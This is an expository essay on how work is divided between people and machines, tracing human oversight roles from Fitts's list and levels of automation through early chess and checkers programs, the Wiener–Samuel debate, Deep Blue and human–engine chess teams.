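# Human roles in supervising and directing AI systems, from chess machines to current oversight

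## The roles a person can have alongside a machine

Human oversight of AI is one case of the older problem of how people and machines should divide work. Psychologists began studying the problem for air-traffic control around 1950, and engineers did so for undersea robots in the 1970s. Chess players faced it when programs became strong enough to advise them, and again when programs could beat every human player. Now anyone who gives an AI system a task has to decide how much of the work to watch. Each field added its own terms, and some, especially "human in the loop", now have several meanings.

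### Seven steps and five roles

A piece of work, such as landing an aircraft or writing a letter, can be divided into seven steps: setting the goal, gathering information, proposing options, choosing one, carrying it out, checking the result and answering for it. The person who answers for the result is the one a customer, an employer or a court will hold to account, often for work that person neither did nor checked. Some steps happen more often than others. A driver sets a destination once, then gathers information, chooses and steers many times a minute.

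A person's role depends on which steps they keep. An operator keeps all seven and uses the machine as a tool, as a crane driver does. A partner gathers information and proposes options alongside the machine, then chooses. A supervisor sets the goal, watches the machine work and can step in while it runs. A manager also sets the goal, but hands out tasks, often several at once, and judges the results without following the work as it happens. A holder of final authority has the recognised right to decide or overrule, even if they do none of the work and are not the better judge. A ship's captain, for example, can overrule the harbour pilot, who knows the channel better.

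| Role | Goal | Information | Options | Choice | Carrying out | Checking | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | person | person, with instruments | person | person | person, through the machine | person | person |
| Partner | person | both | both | person | either | both | person |
| Supervisor | person | machine | machine | machine, unless the person steps in | machine, unless the person steps in | person, during the work | person |
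| Manager | person | machine | machine | machine, within set limits | machine | person, on finished work | person |
| Holder of final authority | anyone | anyone | anyone | anyone, but the person can overrule | anyone | anyone | usually the person |

Real jobs mix these roles, and the types have separate histories. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) is an early description of the partner. Licklider argued that a conventional program needs every alternative laid out beforehand and halts when an unforeseen one arises. Many problems are hard to think through in advance, he argued, and people would solve them faster by trial and error in cooperation with a computer. On the supervisor's role, the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) said that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". European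 policy writing calls the holder of final authority the "human in command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) defines as the ultimate authority over an AI system, even one that runs autonomously.

### Fitts's list

The first systematic attempt to divide work between people and machines came from aviation. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists sketched four possible systems for future air-traffic control: one with no human operators, an automatic one that people monitor, a semi-automatic one in which people handle critical functions such as planning and judgment, and one in which people control the traffic with the help of better displays and computers. To choose among them, the group compared the abilities of people and machines.

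They wrote that people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general principle), and exercising judgment. They considered machines better at five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

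Read literally, the Fitts list implies that each function should go to whichever side, human or machine, performs it better. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend this rule as a fair approximation of how automation proceeds. They also collect objections to the list. One is that it ignores tasks that both sides do well or both do badly. Another, from critics such as Dekker and Woods, is that a machine cannot replace a person in one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. These critics argue that the machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often in ways nobody anticipated.

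In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan, an engineer whose own scheme came a generation later, calls the list obviously out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories. Fitts's group had allowed for this, warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". The list has a more lasting gap. Of the seven steps, it addresses gathering information, proposing options, choosing and carrying out, but not setting the goal or answering for the result. Comparing abilities could hardly settle who should do those two, since an airline's responsibility for a flight, for example, does not depend on its being more capable than the autopilot.

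The group thought people were too inattentive to monitor machines well. They proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines would monitor people, for example with equipment that stops a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace.

### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's list gives each function to one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, looked for positions in between. A teleoperator is a remotely controlled vehicle with sensors and mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build one that worked alone on the sea floor, so they recommended supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and steps in when needed while a machine carries out the task. They also set out ten levels of automation. Most later writers cite the levels in a short wording from 2000, which Johnson, Bradshaw and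 colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce, and which comes to this:

| Level | What the computer does | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | person |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | person |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | person |
| 4 | Suggests one | person |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | person, by approving |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | computer, unless vetoed |
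| 7 | Acts, then always reports | computer |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | computer |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it so decides | computer |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | computer |

The scale's ten levels measure different things rather than increasing amounts of one quantity. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how the computer proposes options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether a person's silence counts as refusal or consent. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. Johnson and colleagues similarly object that the scale mixes reasoning, deciding and acting, and they doubt that its order is right. A computer that only supplies options still settles much of the choice if it filters them and the person has no other way to learn what was possible.

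Some of the trouble came from careless copying. The original was a three-page table with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later authors condensed it to one column about the computer and applied it to whole jobs. Levels are harder to assign to a whole job, because they depend on how the task is defined. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American contest for driverless vehicles, which were fully autonomous at finding their way round the course but might have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Sheridan's defence is that he and Verplank meant the levels to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never as a guide to design.

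*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly addresses the problem with using a single scale from manual to automatic. It splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. For example, a car's navigation system gathers traffic reports and proposes a route, and the driver decides whether to take it and does the steering. With cruise control, the driver picks the speed and the machine holds it. A single scale would put both devices somewhere in the middle, even though the driver's role in one is nearly the opposite of their role in the other.

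*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) suggests that the difference matters in practice. The experiment varied how a person and a machine divided the work in a simulated control task. Performance was significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the machine took over selecting options, people had a lighter workload and a better grasp of the situation, but performance improved only slightly. A designer who knew only that a system was "half automated" could not have predicted either result. The four stages also don't cover setting the goal, checking the result or answering for it.

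### In, on and out of the loop

Most current writing on AI uses three positions instead of ten levels. A person is in the loop if each machine decision needs the person's approval before it takes effect. A person is on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can intervene in time. For example, if a bank's software prepares payments and a clerk must release each one, the clerk is in the loop. If each payment leaves after ten minutes unless the clerk blocks it, the clerk is on the loop. The screen may look the same in both cases, but if the clerk falls ill, payments stop only in the first. The line between being in the loop and on the loop falls between Sheridan and Verplank's levels 5 and 6.

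*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) formally defines the distinction between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. A person is on the loop when the process would reach a decision by default, but they can intervene to prevent, modify or override it. A person is in the loop when the process would produce no output without their contribution. The difference is therefore one of kind, and paying slightly more or less attention does not move a person from one role to the other. The account also credits a person on the loop who deliberately does nothing, since they would have vetoed a faulty output.

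Contrary to common usage, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which adopts this taxonomy, places oversight proper on the loop, on the grounds that someone who assesses a system needs judgment at least partly independent of it. A person who helps to produce each output has less of that independence, and so may approve outputs without properly checking them.

Outside such definitions, the phrase "human in the loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three lineages: aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Axios (2025), in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, lists three things it can mean: people give a chatbot its instructions, take over from an agent at key moments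 such as entering a password, or review the finished work. A company that promises a human in the loop could mean any of these three, which correspond to setting the goal, doing part of the carrying out, and checking in the seven steps.

In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described the human in the loop as the present default, and many expected a move to the human on the loop. One interviewee from the energy industry spoke of releasing the human gradually as confidence in a system grows. A person out of the loop can still have a role. A manager, for example, is usually out of the loop on the individual actions of a task but still sets its goal and answers for its result.

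### One chess move

Chess makes the division of steps unusually easy to see because the rules are fixed and every game leaves a record. An engine is a program that chooses chess moves. The classical kind searches through possible moves and replies, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) trace this split between search and evaluation to Claude Shannon's 1950 work. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Stockfish, a leading engine today, is far stronger.

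Players and engines alike have Elo ratings, numbers for playing strength that take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. From two ratings one can calculate an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player with rating a against an opponent with rating b, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

When a player rated 2000 meets one rated 1800, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.32, so E is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses, though other combinations give the same total. The expected score depends only on the gap between the two ratings. A gap of 800 points gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.01, equivalent to two draws and 98 losses in 100 games. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference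 between the actual and expected scores. Ratings are comparable only among players in the same pool of games.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult engines. In the last round, for example, a player who needs only a draw to win the tournament sets the goal of not losing. The engine has no information about the standings and searches for the best position it can reach. The player enters the position, and the engine returns three candidate moves, scored at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 pawns. The first begins a sharp attack, and the second trades queens. The player chooses the trade, lets the engine analyze the resulting position overnight, and then submits the move. The result goes on the player's record.

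The player still set the goal, chose the move and answered for the result. The engine did nearly all the work on the options and also checked them, so an error in its evaluation could go unnoticed at both steps. Another player might submit the engine's first move every time without looking at the board. That player is formally in the loop, because a person submits every move, but takes no real part in choosing it. Teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, cover the whole range between these two players.

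Ciancarini and Pareschi divide strategic reasoning in chess into nine stages, from representing the board to reflecting on one's own errors, and sort 84 groups of recent studies by stage. The studies concentrate on assessing positions, evaluating alternatives and selecting moves. Fewer address explanation, collaboration between people and machines, or long-range planning, where the tournament leader's preference for a quiet game would matter.

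### One software change

An AI agent carries out more of the steps in a task than an engine, which does one narrow thing and leaves the rest to the person. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys uses of the term and finds no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) counts any software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment. A workable common core is that an AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task of many steps with little instruction along the way.

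Feng and colleagues describe an agent's autonomy by the role of its user, and name five roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. The collaborator is what chess players would call a partner. The other three cover the roles of manager and supervisor, and differ in how often the agent consults the person. A consultant gives preferences and feedback throughout. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes the approver as someone the agent contacts only when a specified risk requires approval. An observer can only monitor.

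Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program that does sums unattended has a great deal. If they are right, better AI does not by itself determine what people will do. Someone still has to decide to hand over a step, though competition and cost may push that decision one way. Users do not always know what was decided. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure of their own role beside an agent, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

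Suppose a developer at an online shop learns that customers who change their address pay for shipping twice. The developer sets the goal by asking an agent to fix the fault and requiring that all existing tests still pass. The agent searches the code, reads the error logs and reproduces the fault. It could hide the second charge on the checkout page or correct the function that creates it. It chooses to correct the function, edits three files and runs the tests. The developer takes no part in gathering information, proposing options or choosing between them, and may never learn that there were two possible repairs.

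Then the developer reads the changed lines and approves them, because the company's system requires human approval for every change. If the agent also wrote new tests for the repair, it has taken over some of the checking. The new version goes out to a few customers and then automatically to more, unless the developer stops the rollout. If the repair fails, the developer is accountable to the company, which is accountable to its customers.

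In one afternoon, the developer managed the overall change, was a bystander while the agent chose a repair, was in the loop at the approval step, and was on the loop during the release. One more sentence in the request, asking to see the possible repairs before the agent edited anything, would have let the developer choose the repair, with the same agent and code.

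## Early game programs and the question of who controls them

Before any game begins, the programmer decides how a game program will choose its moves. If the program becomes a stronger player than the programmer, the programmer can no longer tell its good moves from its mistakes by looking at them. People were already arguing about whether a programmer still controls such a program back when the best chess programs played like beginners.

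### Turing's masters and servants

In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, the mathematician Alan Turing divided the people who work with a computer into its masters and its servants (*Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, reprinted in Copeland, *The Essential Turing*, 2004). The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, which Turing was designing and expected to do the work of about 10,000 people calculating by hand. Its masters would write its programs and think up deeper ways of using it. Its servants would feed it punched cards, collect its data and fix any parts that failed.

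Turing expected the machine to take over the jobs of both masters and servants. Instruments could replace the servants, for example by reading values directly from a curve. The masters would lose their work as it became routine, because routine techniques can be programmed. Turing thought they might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and answering any dangerous suggestion with "well chosen gibberish". On this account, the masters keep whatever has not yet become routine. Turing expected mathematicians' remaining work to consist more and more of philosophical questions about what is possible in principle.

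Turing expected that people would at first treat computers as slaves, giving them only jobs that the user fully understood. The safeguards he described suit such jobs. The programmer would include equations that correct results must satisfy, and if one failed, the machine would stop and display a code identifying the failed check. But a program could also change its own instructions. It might eventually alter them beyond recognition and still do useful work, perhaps more efficiently. Turing compared such a program to a pupil who learns much from a master and adds much more by independent work. Programmers who don't know what the program's results should look like cannot write equations to check them.

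In a 1953 essay on chess, also in Copeland's collection, Turing gave a full set of rules for choosing a move. The program considered each of its moves and every reply, followed captures further, and compared the total value of each side's pieces. Turing had it divide one total by the other instead of subtracting, so that it would trade pieces when ahead. If White has 10 points to Black's 8, the ratio is 1.25. If each side then loses a rook, worth 5 points, the totals are 5 and 3, so the ratio rises to 1.67 while the difference stays at 2.

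Turing ran his program by hand in a game against a weak player, and it lost in 29 moves. He called its play a caricature of his own, with much the same oversights. He still thought a person could program a machine to play better than they did, contrary to the common view. A computer might look a move further ahead than its author could in the same time, though Turing thought this advantage was smaller than people supposed. Counting 30 legal moves might take a person 45 seconds and a machine one second.

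### What Shannon left to the programmer

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, worked out how a general-purpose computer could play. His design, which searches ahead and then scores the positions it reaches, leaves the programmer to decide what makes a position good. Shannon offered a formula as an illustration. If Δ stands for White's number minus Black's, it comes to this:

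score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

The first five terms count kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights together, and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn, and M is the number of legal moves available. The programmer gives the king a value of 200, more than everything else combined, because checkmate decides the game. Shannon described the 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates.

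Small changes to these numbers alter how the machine plays. Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has 12 fewer legal moves than Black. The score is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, so a machine playing White would choose an even position over this one. If the programmer halves the weight on mobility, the score becomes 1 − 0.6, or 0.4, and the machine would choose this position instead. Shannon noted that a programmer could produce a cautious positional player or an attacking one by adjusting the weights. The programmer also decides how far the machine looks ahead and which lines it explores further, and supplies a few hundred standard openings. To stop an opponent from winning the same game repeatedly, the programmer can have the machine choose at random between moves of nearly equal value.

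Shannon thought the machine's main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes. Only a change to the program could improve its play. He thought a self-improving program was possible, but found the methods then available impractical.

The designer of such a program does not control every move in practice, because working out the moves takes too long. Shannon pointed out that the designer can calculate what the machine will do in any position, and so "in a sense can play an equally good game". But looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. Shannon estimated that this would take more than 16 minutes for a machine scoring a million positions a second, while a designer scoring one a second would need about 32 years. Given equal time, Shannon thought, the machine might well play the stronger game.

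### Wiener against Samuel

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that did learn. *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes two methods. In rote learning, the program stored positions, eventually about 53,000, with the scores it had calculated for them. When a later search reached a stored position, the program could reuse its score and so in effect look further ahead. In learning by generalisation, one version of the program adjusted its scoring weights while playing a second version whose weights stayed fixed. If the first version won, the second took over its weights. Otherwise the first was altered at random and tried again. Good amateurs called the resulting program "tricky but beatable", and it eventually beat Samuel.

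Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw a warning in such programs. Many people believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and took this to mean that people can always step in and change what it does. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected both ideas. The argument, which appeared in *Science* that May, has four premises and a conclusion:

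1. A machine can exceed some of its designer's limits. Wiener's evidence was that checkers programs could clearly outplay their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, with tactics and weightings that nobody had foreseen.
2. People may in the end understand everything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it has finished.
3. People who are able to stop a machine must also know in time that they should. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their own limbs.
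4. A machine pursues the goal it has, even where that differs from what its owner wants. A bottle factory set to maximise production could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles.
5. So if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they must make sure beforehand that its purpose "is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. He also compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient. Wiener thought no slave could be completely both.

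Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he argues that a machine has no will and that, barring malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. He says any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones, which it derives by rules the programmer specified. It can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel argued that to think otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reports that newspapers covered the dispute, and that one headline announced that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over.

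*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, gives a fuller version of Samuel's position. By then Samuel's program consistently beat him, which he attributed to its memory, accuracy and speed. In a few seconds it could carry out a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. Samuel expected machines to program and even design other machines, but only after people had shown them how. He thought people would stay on top because they would need to understand the process even better to teach it.

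The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Wiener's argument about purpose does not require the machine to have a will, and his bottle factory has none. Samuel's remark that a person would need years to repeat a few seconds of the program's analysis supports Wiener's second premise. Even if every intention in a program comes from its author, the author may be unable to foresee or stop what the program does. Samuel's objection does weaken the comparison with slaves, because a checkers program has no interests of its own, as a slave does.

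They differed more deeply over whether people can build a capable machine without understanding it. Samuel thought that each advance in machines would require an advance in understanding, and that control would grow with it. He allowed one apparent exception, that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Yet Burck also describes the Perceptron, a machine built by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It learned to recognise letters by automatically strengthening the connections that led to correct answers, so Rosenblatt did not have to work out how to tell the letters apart. Developers now train far larger networks on a similar principle and understand only part of what goes on inside them, which counts against Samuel on this point.

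Wiener and Samuel both changed their views over time. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) comments on a 1952 paper in which Wiener was much calmer than he later became, and traced the dangers of machines to "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel had written in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that the technology was no threat to man, and he now called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". But he admitted that nobody in 1952 could have foreseen how fast and complex computers would become.

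### A move the author would not have found

Suppose a checkers program that has adjusted its weights over thousands of games gives up a piece for no visible gain. Its programmer would never have considered the move, but the program wins twelve moves later.

Samuel could trace the sacrifice to the program's weights, the weights to the results of earlier games, and the use of those results to a rule the programmer wrote. The programmer wanted the program to win, and it did. Wiener could ask what the programmer knew when the program gave up the piece, since a brilliant sacrifice and a programming fault would have looked the same at that point. A programmer who could overrule the move would probably have done so and spoiled a winning game.

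The programmer therefore still controls the goal and the learning rule, and can change either between games or switch the machine off, but can no longer judge individual moves in time to correct them. This loss is harmless in checkers because winning is all that anyone wants from the program and the rules define a win exactly. A factory owner, however, wants many things besides bottles that the production target leaves out.

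Even in checkers, it was hard to specify the goal correctly. Samuel's program at first played the middle of the game aimlessly because its scoring did not favor a quick win over a slow one. Samuel corrected this by lowering a position's score slightly for each move it took to reach, which made the program play for quick wins and delay losses. This was the kind of mistake Wiener feared, and Samuel could fix it because losing a game of checkers does no harm.

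Turing had asked who should get the credit if a chess program found a new and interesting combination of moves. He compared this to a defence minister ordering research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and asked whether the minister or the inventor of the shield deserves the credit. He left the question open. His comparison separates the minister's role of setting the goal from the inventor's role of proposing options, two roles that Samuel conflates when he writes of "intentions". People may still hold the minister responsible if the shield breaks in battle.

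### Licklider's interim

Wiener thought the difference in speed between people and machines was dangerous. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which appeared two months before Wiener's article, Licklider treated the difference mainly as a matter of cost. Many users would have to share a large computer, because it was too fast and too expensive to wait while one person thought.

In the partnership Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, ask the questions, form hypotheses and judge the results. They would also deal with events that are individually very unlikely but together too common to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. It could also evaluate suggested courses of action when there was enough data for a formal analysis. Licklider expected people to set the goals "at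 least in the early years", which leaves open who would set them later.

Part of the evidence for this division came from Licklider's own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he found that each had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours making the results comparable. He then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He was embarrassed to find that what he attempted depended largely on how much clerical work it required.

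If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, Licklider could have done the same thinking in 15 per cent of the time. Any further gain would have required the machine to do some of the thinking. Licklider recorded only his own work and admitted that the sample was inadequate. The record also doesn't show that preparation and thinking can be cleanly separated, since someone plotting a graph by hand may notice things along the way.

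Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems in which people merely do what engineers have failed to automate, and are there more to help the machine than to be helped by it, much like Turing's servants. He did not expect the partnership to be permanent, and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads him as saying that the period of partnership may be temporary but will last long enough to be worth planning for.

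### Who was playing when Deep Blue played

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. None of its developers could have beaten it at chess. Many people had contributed to its play, and the match rules treated their contributions differently depending on when they made them.

Before the match, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane built the machine and wrote its programs. Their scoring function had about 8,000 features, compared with the handful in Shannon's illustration, and they set most of the weights by hand. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against the machine and pointed out positions it misjudged so the programmers could correct the scoring. Benjamin and three other grandmasters also compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions, each with a move that a person had already chosen.

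The rules allowed the team to change the program between games. In the first game a fault made the machine play a pointless rook move, and the programmers fixed it before the second. The opening specialists revised the book as they learned what Kasparov was playing. Miguel Illescas, one of the grandmasters, said in 2009 that on the morning of the sixth game the team had entered a knight sacrifice against a particular defence. Kasparov played that defence the same day, Deep Blue sacrificed the knight, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

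During a game, one of the programmers sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and made the machine's replies on the board, but had no say in choosing them. The team did make some decisions that affected the result, such as whether to accept a draw. In the fifth game of an earlier match, in 1996, the team refused Kasparov's offer of a draw and went on to lose both the game and the match.

In the second game of their 1997 match, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to go after his pawns, as computers usually did. Instead it made a quiet bishop move that took away his chances of counterplay, and he later resigned. Kasparov thought the move looked human, asked for the machine's records and hinted that someone had intervened. IBM published the records only later, and nobody has produced evidence of intervention.

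Both sides knew that people had shaped Deep Blue's play, but they disagreed about whether a person had chosen a move during the game, when only the machine was supposed to be playing. By that standard, the knight sacrifice was legitimate even though a grandmaster had picked it that morning, but the bishop move would have been cheating if a grandmaster had suggested it at the board. Kasparov's assistants, likewise, could help him prepare but not advise him during play. A year later, he played a match in which both players openly consulted engines.

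The suspicion that a person was secretly controlling a chess machine had once been correct. Shannon described the Maelzel Chess Automaton, a supposed chess machine with a human master hidden inside. Edgar Allan Poe concluded that a person was operating it because it sometimes lost, assuming that a true machine would always win. Shannon pointed out that Poe had reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Kasparov inferred a hidden person from a move that seemed too good for a machine. Someone had to look inside the cabinet or read the machine's records to settle either case, because the moves alone were not enough.

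## Human and engine teams in chess

In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult an engine during the game. He called the format Advanced Chess and hoped that combining human strategy with machine calculation would produce the best chess ever played. The engine proposed and checked moves, and the person, as its partner, chose which to play. Over the next ten years, several hundred players competed this way in tournaments. Their results show which human skills mattered once everyone had a strong engine, but give much weaker evidence on whether the person was still needed.

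### León, 1998

Kasparov's opponent was Veselin Topalov, a Bulgarian grandmaster. Crowther (1998), in *The Week in Chess 188*, reported that the players had identical PCs with the engine Fritz 5 and a database of earlier games, and that each had one hour for all his moves. Spectators could watch the variations the players were trying out. With so little time, the players couldn't check every move and had to judge when the engine was worth consulting.

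The match ended 3–3, with two wins each and two draws. Kasparov then won a play-off of fast games played without computers. A month earlier, by his own account, he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess; ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* (2010) gives the score as 5–1. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov explained the difference by saying that the machine had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics. Neither player had to worry about blunders, so both could concentrate on strategy.

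Another cause, according to Crowther's report, was that Kasparov consulted the engine too much. He ran short of time in the first game. On the second day he waited several minutes for the engine to analyse a line, realised that it would never work out the position, and played a move by intuition. Late in the fifth game he relied on the engine when he should have played the position himself, and he would probably have drawn otherwise.

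Luck may explain the score. Kasparov was rated 2825 and Topalov 2740, which gives Kasparov an expected score of 0.62 a game, or 3.7 points from six games. He scored 3, and a shortfall of less than a point is ordinary over six games.

In León the following year, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1, again with engines on both sides. ChessBase attributed the result to Karpov's inexperience with computers, since Anand was one of the most skilled users of its software in the world. Anand was also the higher-rated player by then, so the result doesn't show how much his skill with computers mattered. In the newspaper column *Chess*, Polhill (1998) called the first match "an utterly futile exercise" and thought only the play-off had produced decent chess.

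### The freestyle tournaments

The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was developing a chess supercomputer called Hydra, sponsored eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. They are known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, after the sponsor and a German computer chess magazine. The rules allowed any help, including multiple engines, any hardware, books, teammates and advice from a grandmaster. Entrants played over the internet, usually with 60 minutes each plus 15 seconds a move. They could also leave an engine to play by itself, so centaurs and unaided engines competed in the same events.

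Hydra was the favourite in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a version with 16 processors played without human help and scored 3.5 out of 8. A version with 32 processors had some human help and scored 4, but its team had installed new software two days before the start and had not fully tested it. An unknown team called ZackS scored 6.5, a point more than anyone else.

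One unaided engine, Dieb Fritz, reached the quarter-finals, where it lost to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev and his less powerful computer. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were grandmasters or international masters working with engines. From this, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the most powerful chess-playing entity on the planet.

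ZackS then won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a colleague rated above 2600 and from computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that many spectators suspected Kasparov of secretly helping the winners. Kasparov denied it. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher. Without engines, a player facing a gap of that size would be expected to score about one draw in 160 games, though this figure is rough because American and international ratings come from different pools.

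Later winners had varied backgrounds. A team running Hydra won the second tournament in 2006. Vasik Rajlich, an international master who wrote the engine Rybka, led the team that won the third and the sixth. Two Czech players, Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek, won the fourth. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician with a chess rating of 2163, won the fifth (Nickel, 2007, *Freestyle Chess*). Anson Williams won the seventh. None of these champions reached the final of the eighth, in April 2008, but Cramton did, under a new name.

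### What the two amateurs did

In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) described their method and annotated the third game of the final, the only decisive game of the four.

Much of the work came before the game. Stephen had played more than 10,000 games between engines on the tournament server. In the first game of the final, Dobrov had met the pair's main opening with a move order, and they could find no advantage against it. For the third game they switched to their reserve, a line called the Sozin that Stephen had tried in hundreds of engine games. They also considered Dobrov's habits. Castling on move seven was slightly unusual and might have made him stop and think. They retreated a bishop instead, as most players do, and he gave the routine reply they wanted. On move 16 they advanced a pawn where players usually retreated a bishop, a move Stephen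 had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. By then the pair had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov was spending two or three minutes on each move.

The pair used three ordinary PCs and did most of their analysis with two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, rarely turning to two others. They listed among their main strengths a detailed knowledge of how each engine evaluated particular types of position, so they knew when to distrust a score.

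During play, the human teammates usually narrowed the choice to three moves or fewer, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines. When one found a promising continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' scores. Exploring lines this way helps with the horizon effect, which is an engine's inability to account for anything beyond the depth of its search. Suppose an engine searches eight moves ahead and a plan fails on the tenth. If a person enters the first three moves of the plan and restarts the search, it reaches the eleventh move and finds the failure. This takes time away from other lines, so the method depends on picking the right line to follow.

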